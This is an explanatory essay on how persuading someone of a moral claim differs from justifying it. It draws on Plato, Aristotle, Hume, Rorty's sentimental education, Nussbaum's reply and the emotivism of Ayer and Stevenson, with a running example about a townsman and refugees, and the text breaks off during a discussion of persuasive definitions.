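# Rhetorical persuasion and rational justification in moral argument

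## How does persuading someone of a moral claim differ from justifying it?

Moral argument is the attempt to get someone to accept, through talk, that an act or policy is right or wrong. Persuasion means causing someone to accept a claim by words or images, whether or not the speaker gives good reasons. Justification means showing that the claim deserves acceptance. Rhetoric is the practice and study of persuading an audience by argument, feeling and the speaker's character, and the term is not necessarily pejorative in philosophy. Philosophers have disagreed since ancient Athens about how closely persuasion and justification are connected. They also disagree about whether a speaker can justify a claim only to a particular audience, or whether a moral claim can deserve acceptance from everyone, including people nobody will ever persuade.

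### The townsman and the refugees

A townsman is decent to his neighbours. When the river flooded the lower street, he took in a family he barely knew. Several hundred refugees now camp outside the town, and he says they are no concern of his.

A visitor argues with him. She asks why he took the family in, and he answers that people who lose their homes through no fault of their own should get shelter from those who can spare it. She points out that the refugees lost their homes through no fault of their own, and that the town hall is empty. He thinks it over and agrees that the town should open the hall.

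Suppose a different visitor had come, with no principle to offer. He tells the townsman about a woman in the camp who ran a bakery until soldiers burned her street, and who then walked for eleven nights with her small son. The townsman asks what happened to the boy. By the end of the evening he agrees that the town should open the hall.

Both visitors persuaded him, but we cannot tell whether either also justified the claim just from whether they used an argument or a story. The first visitor might have cheated by arguing that the town charter promises hospitality to guests, that the refugees are guests, and that the charter therefore covers them, while using "guest" in two different senses. If the townsman missed the shift, he would have changed his mind because of an argument that does not support its conclusion. The baker's story might be true and typical of the camp, and it might contain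 facts that matter by the townsman's own standards, so it could give him a good reason to change his mind.

It is easy to persuade someone of a claim without justifying it. Suppose a third visitor tells an equally vivid and true story about a refugee who robbed the farmer who fed him, and by nightfall the townsman wants the camp cleared. The two conclusions conflict, so a story's power to convince him cannot be what makes its conclusion worth accepting. A justified claim can also fail to persuade. The townsman may find no fault in the first visitor's reasoning and still leave the hall shut because he is tired or stubborn, which does not make her argument any worse.

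### Belief, knowledge and the means of persuasion

The classic treatment of this difference is a short exchange in Plato's *Gorgias* (454–455, trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of oratory, has defined his art as the power to persuade courts and assemblies. Socrates gets him to admit that teachers persuade too, since whoever teaches arithmetic persuades pupils about odd and even numbers. Socrates then argues that having learnt something differs from merely believing it, because there can be false beliefs but no false knowledge. Yet people come to both through persuasion, so one kind of persuasion must produce knowledge and another must produce belief without knowledge. Gorgias concedes that orators use the second kind when they speak about right and wrong. Socrates adds that this is because nobody could teach such a crowd such important matters in so short a time.

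On this account, persuasion is compatible with justification, since a good teacher does both at once. When Socrates blames the size of the crowd and the shortness of the time, he assumes that there is something to know about right and wrong, as there is about odd and even. He does not argue for that assumption here, and much of the later dispute is about whether he was entitled to it.

Gorgias himself gives an example of good reasons failing to persuade. In the longer text at Perseus, an online library of classical works, he recalls visiting patients with his brother, a doctor. Some refused medicine or surgery, and when the doctor couldn't persuade them, Gorgias did so by rhetoric alone. He also boasts that an assembly choosing a public physician would pick an orator over a doctor. By his account, the same skill can persuade a sick man to take medicine he needs or a city to hire someone who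 knows no medicine.

Plato's pupil Aristotle was less alarmed. In his *Rhetoric* he defined the art as the ability to see, in any given case, what means of persuasion are available, and he counted three that a speaker can supply through the speech itself:

- character, when the speech makes the speaker seem worth believing;
- feeling, when the speech puts the hearers into a state of mind that alters their judgement;
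- argument, when the speech proves something or appears to.

All three could have influenced the townsman. The first visitor relied on an argument of the kind Aristotle called an enthymeme, a short deduction from things the audience already accepts, often with a step left unsaid. The second relied on feeling. Neither would have had much success if he had thought they were liars.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Aristotle knew that an unnoticed fallacy persuades much as a real proof does, and he treated rhetoric as neutral between true and false, just and unjust. But he held that what is true and just is by nature easier to prove, so if the wrong side wins, the speakers on the right side have themselves to blame. If he was correct, persuasion and justification would tend to converge over time. However, he asserted this more than he showed it,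 and in his ethics he doubted that speeches could make most people good.

Aristotle's Rhetoric seems inconsistent about appeals to feeling. In the opening chapter he complains that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, but in the next he lists arousing feeling among the proper means of persuasion. Scholars have proposed several ways to reconcile the passages. One is that he objected to stock appeals that distract from the case but accepted feelings that the facts of the case arouse. He defined anger as a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker who arouses anger by pointing to a slight that is part of the case is still addressing the case.

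### Three questions that disputes run together

Aristotle's complaint about the carpenter's rule concerns which means are fair, and that is a different matter from which means work. Three questions need separate answers:

- What causes moral views to change?
- What makes a way of changing them legitimate?
- Does any moral claim hold for everyone?

Suppose someone found that stories change ten times as many minds as arguments do. The count would include liars' stories, so it would not show which stories are fair to tell, or whether the townsman ought to have helped the refugees before any visitor came. A person can believe that this duty holds for everyone and still tell the baker's story because it works, or believe that no moral claim holds for everyone and still object to deceiving the townsman. Writers often answer several of the questions together. Fernandes, in *Richard Rorty On Rights*,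 sums up a 1993 lecture by the American philosopher Richard Rorty in three ideas: that we cannot justify human rights, that reason is useless for promoting them, and that we should turn to "sentimental education" instead. The claim about justification could be true even if the claim about what promotes rights were false, or the other way round.

The best-known claim on the causal side is the Scottish philosopher David Hume's argument that reason alone can never move anyone to act, made in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argued that reasoning either compares ideas, as mathematics does, or traces causes and effects, and that neither supplies an impulse. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what will pay the debt, and without some such desire the sum would not move him. Similarly, learning that one thing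 causes another does not move a person who cares about neither. Hume thought that passions move people, and the philosophy magazine IAI, in *How Would Hume Explain Our Political Divisions?*, explains a passion as an emotion, feeling or desire. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that a passion cannot be false, because it does not represent anything. It can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a mistaken belief or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Without either mistake, he wrote, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

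On Hume's account, the first visitor succeeded because the townsman already cared about something, perhaps people without homes, or perhaps only treating like cases alike. Hume thought that calm passions such as benevolence disturb people so little that they mistake them for reason. But he also thought reason could change a passion by correcting a false belief behind it. If the townsman fears the refugees because he thinks they are soldiers in disguise, evidence that they are families should end his fear.

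How much follows from this is less clear than the famous line suggests. Hume was explaining action, and a man may sincerely accept that the town should open the hall without doing anything about it. It also does not follow directly that the townsman has no duty if the refugees do not move him. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that a person has a moral reason only if it can move him.

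### Two senses of "valid"

Written out in full, the first visitor's argument runs:

1. People who lose their homes through no fault of their own should get shelter from those who can spare it.
2. The refugees lost their homes through no fault of their own.
3. The town can spare them shelter.
4. So the refugees should get shelter from the town.

The argument is logically valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. This is close to Aristotle's definition of a deduction, in which something new follows necessarily from what the speakers have supposed. But a rival argument is also valid: people owe help only to members of their own community; the refugees are not members; so the townsman owes them no help. Because both arguments are valid, logic gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

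The argument does not even force the townsman to open the hall. He cannot consistently accept the three premises and reject the conclusion, but he can keep the hall shut and give up the principle. He might say that he had put it too broadly and meant only neighbours. The visitor has shown him that his beliefs conflict, but he still has to decide which to drop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle recognised that dialectic, his method of debate, could test whether a set of statements was consistent, but that this did not prove any of them true.

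When people call a moral claim "valid", they usually mean that it merits acceptance. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas used "validity claim" in this wider sense, for a speaker's implicit claim that what they say is true, morally right or sincere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the phrase does not carry the logician's narrow meaning. The distinction matters because an argument with absurd premises can be logically valid, and a claim such as "the town should shelter the refugees" can merit acceptance even if the only argument anyone has offered for it is a bad one.

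### What the principle rests on

The townsman's principle, then, also needs support. The visitor could derive it from a more general principle, but the townsman could ask what supports that one. She could stop at something he happens to accept, which would be enough for him and people like him. Or she could look for a universal ground, meaning a basis for the claim that holds for every rational person, whatever their culture or feelings.

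Hem Paudel (2010), in *Acting in an Antifoundational World*, a master's thesis on Rorty and rhetoric, lists the usual candidates for foundations: universal reason, a shared human nature, transcendental ideas, and divine authority. Paudel divides the belief in such foundations into two parts, that absolute standards exist and that people can come to know them. A person might accept the first part without the second. For example, they might think there is a fact about what the townsman owes the refugees but have no hope that anyone will ever establish it.

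Antifoundationalism is the view that moral and other beliefs neither have nor need a basis outside human practices of giving reasons. Someone who thinks ethics needs such a basis but lacks one will end up a sceptic. An antifoundationalist thinks people can give and ask for reasons perfectly well without one, and may still call some reasons better than others. For example, Michael Byron (2009), in *Human Rights*, finds devastating objections to every major attempt to give human rights a universal rational justification, and then defends rights on pragmatic grounds.

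The British philosopher Simon Blackburn, as Paudel reports, uses maps to object to antifoundationalism. He points out that once mapmakers have settled their conventions, the landscape determines whether a map is right, and a hill-walker who treats the cliffs on it with ironic detachment is likely to get hurt. Paudel answers on Rorty's behalf that a map can serve travellers better than its rivals without being a truer copy of the land. The objection has obvious force for hills, but it is harder to say what corresponds to the cliffs when the claim is that the town should open its hall. Philosophers disagree about that even when they agree about maps.

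### The main answers

Rorty held that moral change comes mostly from stories that widen sympathy, and that no argument grounds ethics for everyone. Emotivists such as the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson hold that moral statements serve largely to express attitudes and arouse them in others, so influencing people is part of the purpose of moral language. Kantians, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, hold that reason alone binds every rational agent to certain moral conclusions, whatever that agent feels. Habermas located the universal element in the practice of arguing. He held that anyone who argues in earnest already makes claims that would have to be defensible to everyone concerned. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so the townsman was either right or wrong about the refugees before the first visitor arrived.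 The American philosopher John Rawls sought a position in between. He proposed that people justify moral views by adjusting principles and considered judgements to each other until they fit, and that citizens with different creeds can agree on political principles for reasons of their own.

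## What did Rorty say changes moral minds?

Richard Rorty (1931–2007) belonged to the pragmatist tradition of the American philosophers William James and John Dewey. Pragmatists of his kind asked which descriptions of human beings are useful, and for what, and gave up asking which one is accurate. He applied this approach to morality most directly in *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*, which he delivered as an Oxford Amnesty Lecture in 1993 and reprinted in a book in 1998. The three ideas in Fernandes's summary of the lecture come from a longer argument, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

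### From Bosnia to sentimental education

Rorty opened with the war in Bosnia. He quoted the journalist David Rieff, who had reported that a Serb guard drove a delivery van over Muslim prisoners while they lay on the ground awaiting interrogation. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who do such things do not think they are violating human rights, because they do not count their victims as fellow human beings. Crusaders drew the same line between humans and infidel dogs. Thomas Jefferson could own slaves and still find it self-evident that all men have inalienable rights, because he had convinced himself that the minds of black people, like those of animals, ran more on sensation than on reflection.
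2. Telling such a person that his victims share a human essence, such as reason, does not move him. He can agree that all humans have rights and deny that these are humans in the sense that matters.
3. The growth of what Rorty called the human rights culture seems to owe little or nothing to increased moral knowledge, and a great deal to people hearing sad and sentimental stories.
4. So anyone who wants that culture to spread should stop looking for its foundations and put the effort into sentimental education, which widens the range of people whom others see as like themselves.

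Training in rational inquiry does not guarantee that someone will see a stranger as human. In a lecture, the historian Michael Ignatieff recalls Dr Pannwitz, the German scientist who examined the prisoner Primo Levi at Auschwitz. Pannwitz looked at Levi, a fellow chemist, as though they belonged to different species.

Rorty was thinking less of camp doctors than of people who treat a narrow circle impeccably and don't much care what happens to anyone outside it. Such people are far more common than the clever egoist who asks why he should be moral at all, and Rorty believed that philosophers since Plato had wasted their effort on the egoist. The townsman who took in a flooded family and ignored the refugees is a mild example of the more common case. Proving to him that he ought to be moral is no use, because he already is moral towards everyone he thinks matters.

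He lacks a reason to care about a stranger who is no relation of his and whose habits he dislikes. Philosophers have traditionally answered that the stranger is a fellow human being. Rorty thought this begged the question, since the townsman doubts whether belonging to the same species is enough to make someone his concern. In the lecture, Rorty preferred answers that start a story, such as describing what it is like to be far from home among strangers, or pointing out that the stranger could become the listener's daughter-in-law or that her mother would grieve for her.

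Rorty took parts of this view from two other philosophers. Eduardo Rabossi, an Argentine philosopher and jurist, had argued that the human rights culture is simply a fact about the world since the Holocaust, and that the search for its philosophical foundations is outdated. Rorty adopted the phrase "human rights culture" and agreed with Rabossi's conclusion. He thought philosophers still had the modest job of summarising in general principles the moral intuitions that people in that culture already share, which could make its institutions more predictable and effective. But he did not think the summary would give those intuitions any new support.

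Rorty owed more to Annette Baier, a New Zealand-born philosopher who wrote on Hume. *Why can't a man be more like a woman*, his review of her book *Moral Prejudices*, contrasts her picture of human beings with the Kantian one. Kantians emphasise people's separateness and autonomy, while Baier, following Hume, emphasised their dependence on one another and their capacity for benevolence. Rorty compared the typical American moral philosopher to a judge who reinterprets principles until they fit each other and the public's changed intuitions. Novelists, anthropologists and journalists appear before the court as special pleaders. In this picture the public's intuitions have changed before the judge starts, and Rorty sympathised with the people who had changed them. He borrowed from Baier the idea of moral progress as a "progress of sentiments", in which people become better able to see their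 similarities to very different people as outweighing the differences.

Rorty thought that sentimental education requires security. *The Role of Sentiment in Grounding Human Rights* quotes his remark in the lecture that it "only works on people who can relax long enough to listen". By security he meant a life with so little risk that a person's self-respect does not depend on being different from others. Someone who expects to be robbed or shot next week has little attention to spare for how things look to strangers, and where clans are at war, extending one's loyalties beyond one's own can be very dangerous. Rorty therefore did not want to call people like the Serb guard irrational. He thought it more useful to describe them as lacking security and sympathy than as lacking some truth that other people possess.

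### Vocabularies and redescription

The theory behind the lecture is in Rorty's book *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). Its basic unit is the vocabulary, a whole way of describing things together with the standards for using it. Rorty thought argument works only where people already share a vocabulary. Two detectives who agree on what counts as an alibi can work out whether a suspect is guilty. But Aristotle's and Newton's ways of describing motion each bring their own idea of what counts as a good reason, and so do describing a man as sinful and describing him as ill. If a reformer argues in the old vocabulary, its standards will count against her, and if she argues in the new one, she assumes what her opponent denies.

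A person's final vocabulary is the set of words she uses to justify her actions, beliefs and life. Rorty called it final because, if someone doubts the worth of those words, she can defend them only by using them again. It includes thin words such as "good" and "right" and more local ones such as "decency", "rigorous" and "creative". In the passage that Triarchy Press' *Final Vocabulary* reproduces, Rorty says that people rely mostly on the local ones. The townsman would probably be more persuasive if he appealed to "neighbour" rather than "good".

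The same passage defines an ironist as someone who has deep and continuing doubts about her final vocabulary because she has met people or books with impressive alternatives. She realises that no argument phrased in her own vocabulary can confirm or remove these doubts, and she does not think that vocabulary is closer to reality than anyone else's. Rorty followed the political theorist Judith Shklar in defining liberals as people who think cruelty is the worst thing we do. A liberal ironist is wholly committed to opposing cruelty but does not believe she could prove to a cruel person that he is wrong.

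Rorty thought that redescription moves people from one vocabulary to another when argument cannot. The reformer describes one thing after another in new words until other people, often younger ones, want to talk that way too. In *Feminism and Pragmatism*, Rorty applied this to the women's movement. He wrote that until someone has a dream and a voice to describe it, only the oppressor's language is available, and what people later call an abomination looks like nature or fate. A secretary in 1960 whose employer kept touching her might have called it bad luck or part of the job. Once she had the term "sexual harassment", she could say that he had wronged her and eventually make that claim in court.

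Sentimental stories redescribe people. Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel* quotes the introduction to the 1989 book, where Rorty says that we come to see others as "one of us" through detailed description of unfamiliar people and redescription of ourselves. He said this was a task for ethnography, journalism, comic books, docudramas and above all novels, and expressly not for theory. The second visitor's story redescribed "the refugees" as a baker with a small son. It may also have changed how the townsman saw himself, from a man defending his town to a man with a dry house and an empty hall down the road.

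On Rorty's view, the first visitor was lucky. Her argument worked because the townsman was already prepared to count refugees among "people who lose their homes". A man who saw them as vermin would have accepted her principle but denied that it applied to them. To persuade him, she would have had to start with the baker or with his own fears. If the flood had ruined the town's grain, she might have done best to show him first that there was enough to eat.

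One can accept much of this and still think Rorty took too narrow a view of where argument can work. The townsman and his visitors speak the same language and agree about floods, children, bakeries and soldiers, and they agree that cruelty is bad. Few moral disputes involve a gap as wide as the one between Aristotle and Newton. When people agree on this much, an argument can usually get started, even if it can't settle the dispute. Rorty could reply that agreeing on a thousand words helps little if the parties differ on the one that matters, such as "us". That reply works well for the guard in Bosnia but is less convincing for the townsman.

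Another complaint is that redescription may not give people a reason to change their minds. *Rorty’s Rhetoric of Anticipatory Retrospective* (2007), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, observes that Rorty often wrote as if looking back from a future in which everyone had adopted his way of talking. The post grants that the change he wanted would be a sort of conversion. But the prospect of conversion is not itself a reason to convert. For example, I might know that a year in a certain sect would make me delighted to have joined, and that would be a reason to stay away.

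Rorty could answer that he was describing the future so that readers could decide whether they liked it, judging by what they care about now. This is reasonable, and it is also close to giving reasons. If a reader finds that the proposed future serves her present concerns, her old vocabulary has helped to justify the new one.

### What Rorty did not claim

Rorty rejected the position that every moral view is as good as any other, though readers have often attributed it to him. He did so most fully in a 2006 lecture at the University of Chicago, *Dewey and Posner on Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Rorty, 2007). He was answering the American judge Richard Posner, who had written that it is provincial to say that we are right about slavery and the Greeks were wrong. Rorty agreed, but said that every judgement anyone makes about anything is also provincial, and that we have no other criteria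 to use. Galileo depended on expensive new lenses, but nobody thinks this counts against Copernican astronomy. Likewise, modern people may have needed wealth and luck to get along without slaves, but they can still be morally better for having done so.

He went further than many of his critics would expect. In the Chicago lecture he says that the modern West knows much more about right and wrong than it did two centuries ago. He also says that truths of all kinds are eternal and absolute, so that flogging was a cruel punishment even when nearly everyone thought otherwise. What is parochial is justification, because people can only test a belief against the other beliefs and standards they have at the time. Rorty thus separated the truth of a moral claim from anybody's ability to prove it to all comers. (Whether people who argue with each other must aim at more than that was the subject of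 his long exchange with Habermas.)

Rorty allowed that inference matters within a vocabulary, where people use it to settle questions. In a 1983 article, excerpted on the web page *Richard Rorty on Human Rights and Free-loading Atheists*, he described good political talk in democracies as an exchange of anecdotes about what various practices have done in the past and predictions of what will happen if people change them. Predictions involve inference. He added that liberals of his sort avoid general principles except where the situation calls for them. In Chicago he quoted the poet Shelley, who compared reason to an instrument and imagination to the agent that uses it. The comparison ranks reason below imagination, but it also implies that imagination needs reason to get much done.

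The two lectures are hard to reconcile, however. In 1993 Rorty credited stories with a success that he denied to reason. In 2006 he said he saw no point in sorting persuasion into rational and nonrational kinds, and he refused even to ask whether the suffragettes had won by reason or by singlemindedness. If there is no point in the sorting, there can't be much point in saying that sentiment changed people's minds and reason didn't. The most sensible way to reconcile the lectures is to read the 1993 one as comparing stories with philosophical theories of human nature, since we can tell a novel from a treatise without deciding which of them is rational. This reading leaves open whether Rorty could still tell persuasion from manipulation, which is a problem for any view that treats the two as closely related.

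### What works and what is grounded

Rorty used his causal claim about stories to support his philosophical claim that human rights have no universal ground. In the 1993 lecture, he said that moral knowledge of the kind Plato hoped for probably does not exist, because it seems to have contributed nothing to the human rights culture.

This is a weak inference. Most people who wash their hands before a meal do so because a parent nagged them or because dirt disgusts them, and very few have looked at the evidence about germs. A historian could explain the spread of hand-washing almost entirely by nagging and disgust, and germs would still exist. The causal claim does count against the view that everyone has a faculty that reveals moral truths and reliably moves them to act, which is hard to reconcile with Jefferson's household. But the history of sentimental novels is compatible with the view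 that moral truths are difficult to see, or that people see them and ignore them.

It also isn't clear that stories and moral knowledge are rivals. The townsman learned several things about the camp from the baker's story. A moral realist can say that he also learned that the refugees had a claim on him, and that people usually learn such things this way. The human rights culture could then have come entirely from stories and still be a growth in moral knowledge. Rorty's remark in Chicago that we know more about right and wrong than our ancestors fits this description rather well. He would have insisted that "know" here means only that our beliefs are true and pass our own tests, and that they don't rest on a human essence. Perhaps he was right, but he would then need some support other than the history for denying that there is such an essence.

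As a pragmatist, Rorty would say that a ground for ethics isn't worth arguing about if it makes no difference to what anyone does. That may be a good reason to lose interest in whether such a ground exists, but it doesn't answer the question.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A speaker who tells the townsman that reason requires him to open the hall might be more persuasive than the storyteller, even if Rorty is right that reason doesn't require it.

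Each claim therefore needs its own support. The philosophical claim rests on the argument about vocabularies. The causal claim needs evidence from history and experiments, and Rorty offered little of either beyond well-chosen examples. His practical advice depends mostly on the causal claim, because shifting effort to sentimental education is justified only if it works better than the alternatives.

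### Nussbaum on what theory adds

In *On Moral Progress*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2007) replied to Rorty's Chicago lecture, but her reply also applies to his lecture on human rights. She agrees with Rorty that moral progress is real and that cultivating the imagination is one of its most important ingredients. She disagrees about how much philosophical theory adds, and argues largely through Kant.

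Kant granted that ordinary people have mostly sound moral beliefs. But people are competitive and want others to think well of them, so when acting on those beliefs requires sacrifice, they quibble with them and make exceptions for themselves. Kant's example was the European trading states. Their citizens generally agreed that people owe strangers humane treatment, yet they conquered other people's countries, called this "visiting", and counted the inhabitants as nothing.

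Nussbaum thinks a theory worked out in advance gives people something to rely on when this happens. A person can ask whether she is making an exception for herself, or using someone merely as a means. She can also apply her principles to cases she had neglected. If she has thought about human dignity but never about foreigners, a good theory leads her to ask what she owes them. Even strange phrases like "the kingdom of ends" can help, because they make habitual judgements look unfamiliar. Nussbaum compares this to the theatre of Bertolt Brecht, who wanted audiences to stop identifying with the characters so that they could judge the situation. This is a difficulty for a programme of sentimental education, which relies on getting people to identify with others.

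She thinks theory has uses besides steadying individuals. Harmful practices often have theories behind them, and she thinks only a better theory can displace a bad one in places like the World Bank. Her example is the assumption that a country's quality of life is just its output per head. The economist Amartya Sen's work on human capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, challenged that assumption and became influential through the United Nations' Human Development Reports. Theories can also guide the design of institutions, as the ideas of Locke, Montesquieu and the Stoics guided the founders of the United States.

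In each of Nussbaum's cases, philosophical ideas were present when something improved, but she does not try to measure how much they contributed, and she readily says that they did not do it alone. Sen's ideas reached governments because Mahbub ul Haq, who ran the reports, insisted on simplifying and dramatising them against the economists' wishes. Kant is also a difficult case for her, because he had the theory and still wrote badly about women. Nussbaum replies that we are meant to trust a theory's argument, not its author, and that John Stuart Mill showed that the sexism of liberal thinkers was a failure to apply their own principles. This seems right as a defence of the theory. But it gives less reassurance that theory guards against self-serving thought, since Mill's book appeared more than eighty years after Kant's *Groundwork*.

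Rorty never answered Nussbaum, because he died while his lecture was going to press. He could have accepted much of what she said. "The kingdom of ends" is a brilliant redescription, and so is "human development" as a name for what poor countries need. In Chicago he had already declined to rank the contributions of philosophers, poets, novelists, economists and lawyers. Nussbaum's account of how theory helps also doesn't require the theory to hold for every rational person, so a theory that a community built for its own use could still keep its members from going wrong.

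So his philosophical claim survives her reply, but the reply weakens his advice to concentrate on sentimental education *instead*. If theories sometimes keep people honest, displace worse theories and shape institutions, then how to divide effort between stories and theories is an open practical question, and Rorty had no figures to settle it.

Nussbaum and Rorty disagree more deeply about what goes on in the mind of the person doing wrong. Nussbaum, like Kant, thinks wrongdoers often deceive themselves. On her view, the coloniser half knows what he is doing, so an argument can expose his self-deception. Rorty thinks such people's sympathy has never extended to their victims, so they have nothing to hide from themselves. Not all of his own examples support this. He says that Jefferson had "convinced himself" about the minds of black people, which suggests that Jefferson presumably had some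 inkling to overcome. The captors in Rieff's report sexually humiliated their prisoners, and people do not ordinarily try to humiliate what they take to be an animal. Some perpetrators may well fit Rorty's description, but a sharp argument is more useful than he allowed for those who fit Nussbaum's.

### When sympathy fails

Critics have also objected that human rights exist for cases where sympathy has failed. People don't need a treaty to make them protect those they already love. The prisoners in Bosnia needed protection from a man who felt nothing for them, and it was too late to develop his sympathy through novels.

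If sympathy needs security, as Rorty says, it will be scarcest in wars, famines and collapsing states, where people commit many of the worst abuses. Sympathy is also uneven in good times, since it tends to go to people whose stories have been told well. A town may feel for one refugee, a baker, but not for the thousand others in the camp, whereas a rule that every refugee gets a bed covers them all. *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* (2009), an article reassessing Rorty's contribution to human rights theory, concludes that sentimental education is not an adequate response on its own. It proposes combining his attention to suffering, sympathy and security with an analysis of who is responsible for what. For example, if the town's own merchants sold the soldiers their gunpowder, the town may owe the refugees something however little anyone there feels for them.

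Rorty anticipated part of this in the 1993 lecture, where he admitted that it is revolting to think that the weak must wait for comfortable and powerful people to become nicer. He thought this was why so many readers still hope for a moral law that binds the powerful whatever they feel. But wanting such a law does not show that it exists, and a guard who ignores his prisoners' screams will also ignore a law of reason.

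The best answer open to him is that courts, treaties and peacekeepers don't need a universal ground either. They need people who will pay for them, staff them and obey them. Those people can be far from the fighting and secure enough to listen, so sentimental education can reach them even when it can't reach the guard. They also don't have to agree on why cruelty is wrong. Rorty pointed out in Chicago that even a very conservative American judge would now call flogging a cruel punishment, although the drafters of the constitutional ban on such punishments did not. He added that judges can recognise cruelty without being able to define it. He said agreement on practices is enough, and he read Rawls in much the same spirit.

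This is a good defence of the claim that rights need no foundation, but it gives principles a bigger role than the 1993 lecture suggests. A judge who finds a refugee tiresome may still rule in his favour because the statute requires it. She is then reasoning from a rule to a case, and the rule leads her to a decision that her sympathy would not. Rorty could reply that stories made her the kind of person who respects such rules and that earlier stories got the statute passed, and he may be right. But a legal system that also relied on stories at the hearing would fail the tiresome refugee, who is one of the people it is for. Ignatieff, who accepts Rorty's definition of moral progress, also calls human rights the language that systematically embodies the intuition that every human being is entitled to equal moral consideration. Stories about particular people do not easily make moral consideration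 systematic in this way.

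## Are moral statements themselves attempts to influence feelings?

Rorty said a lot about how people come to talk differently about right and wrong but little about what those words mean, which is where the emotivists began. They held that when the visitor tells the townsman that the town ought to open its hall, she is expressing an attitude and trying to get him to share it, and that this is what "ought" is mainly used for. If they were right, a moral claim is already an attempt to persuade before anyone supports it with an argument or a story.

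### Ayer's exclamation marks

A book that the philosopher A. J. Ayer published in 1936 established him as the leading English representative of logical positivism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. Positivists of his kind held that a sentence tells us something about the world only if observation could count for or against it. Moral sentences were a difficulty because they seem to tell us something about the world, but it is hard to say what observation would test them.

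In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer argued that moral sentences can't be translated into statements of fact about people. "Wrong" can't mean "generally disapproved of", because someone can say that a generally approved practice is wrong without contradicting himself. He used the same argument against "disapproved of by me" and "bad for the general happiness". He also rejected the idea that people intuit moral truths, because intuitions conflict and nobody has a test for deciding between them.

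Ayer thought that moral words add no factual content. If I say "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", the only fact I state is that you stole it. Calling it wrong is like using a tone of horror or adding special exclamation marks. "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact at all, so it is neither true nor false. On Ayer's view, it expresses my disapproval without reporting that I disapprove, just as a person's tone can show boredom without his saying that he is bored. He added that moral words also serve to arouse feeling and prompt action. "It is your duty to tell the truth" is close to a command, while "it is good to tell the truth" is little more than a suggestion.

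G. E. Moore had objected to an older theory, which held that moral statements only describe the speaker's feelings. He argued that if this were true, two people could never disagree about whether thrift is a virtue. One would be saying that he approved of it and the other that he didn't, and both could be right. Ayer accepted that his own theory had a similar consequence. He said that people dispute about motives, effects and circumstances, never really about values, and hope that someone who agrees with them about the facts will come to feel as they do. This usually works, because the people arguing have mostly had the same moral education. When it fails, they say that the other person's moral sense is undeveloped, which Ayer considered just abuse.

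On this account, the first visitor did everything an arguer can do. The townsman already disapproved of leaving blameless people without shelter, and she showed him that the refugees were blameless, which is a question of fact. She would have had no argument against someone who had his facts straight but held that people owe help only to members of their own community.

### Stevenson on disagreement

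Stevenson agreed that moral words express and arouse attitudes, but he thought that when one person calls something good and another calls it bad, they really do disagree. They disagree in attitude: one is for it and the other is against it, they cannot both be satisfied, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. Doctors who argue about the cause of an illness disagree in belief, since their opposed beliefs cannot both be true. Disagreement in attitude is different from disagreement *about* attitudes. In *Facts and Values*, a collection of his essays, Stevenson (1963) points out that two people can hold opposed beliefs about what voters think of a tax without having opposed attitudes to it, just as they can hold opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds.

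Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute. The union says that the workers ought to get more, and the company says that they ought not to. They probably disagree in belief too, perhaps about the cost of living or what the company can afford. But the clash of attitudes determines which of these beliefs matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant because, Stevenson explains, it won't change anyone's attitude. The clash also determines when the argument ends. Once the company favours the raise, the union will stop pressing its point about living costs, even if the company still doesn't believe it.

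Stevenson made the case for reading moral words this way in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), which set three conditions for an account of "good". People must be able to disagree intelligently about what is good. Goodness must have "magnetism", so that anyone who recognises something as good becomes more inclined to favour it. And scientific method alone must not be enough to discover what is good. Defining "good" as "approved of by most people" fails the last two conditions, because someone could recognise that a thing was good without being drawn to it, and a vote would settle every moral question. Stevenson concluded that the major use of moral statements is to change people's attitudes, which he likened to irrigating a desert rather than describing it. Earlier theories, he argued, had gone wrong by treating these statements as descriptions of attitudes.

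### "Do so as well"

For Stevenson, a word has emotive meaning if the history of its use has given it a tendency to express or arouse feelings. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but a speaker who uses the first will seem to invite contempt for her, even if he means no harm. Emotive meaning is therefore more stable than a speaker's purpose. "I am loaded down with work" can be news, a hint or a bid for sympathy, depending on who says it to whom, but its meaning stays the same.

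In his best-known analysis, Stevenson offered "I do like this; do so as well" as a rough equivalent of "This is good". In *Ethics and Language* (1944) he used a version with "approve" as a working model. Both versions describe the speaker's attitude and tell the hearer to share it. He said from the start that the analysis was inaccurate. A person cannot like something just by trying, so an order to like it is pointless. "This is good" works by suggestion, drawing the hearer's attention to the thing rather than to his own attitude. Stevenson compared it to a mother who tells her children "we all like to be neat" in the hope of making it true.

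Stevenson thought this subtlety left room for give and take, because the hearer can easily reply with a suggestion of his own. Leslie Allan, who defends Stevenson's theory, similarly describes a moral speaker as inviting the hearer to share an attitude. But Stevenson also wrote that a moral sentence produces its changes in a "less fully conscious way" than a command does, and critics later worried about this kind of influence.

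### Changing attitudes by changing definitions

Stevenson noticed that people can also use emotive meaning to change attitudes while appearing only to explain a word. In a persuasive definition, the speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while its emotive meaning stays much the same. He imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired these qualities, so the word became a compliment, and they began to use it loosely for anyone they admired for similar reasons. Then someone who cared more about imaginative sensitivity announced that this was the *true* meaning of "culture".

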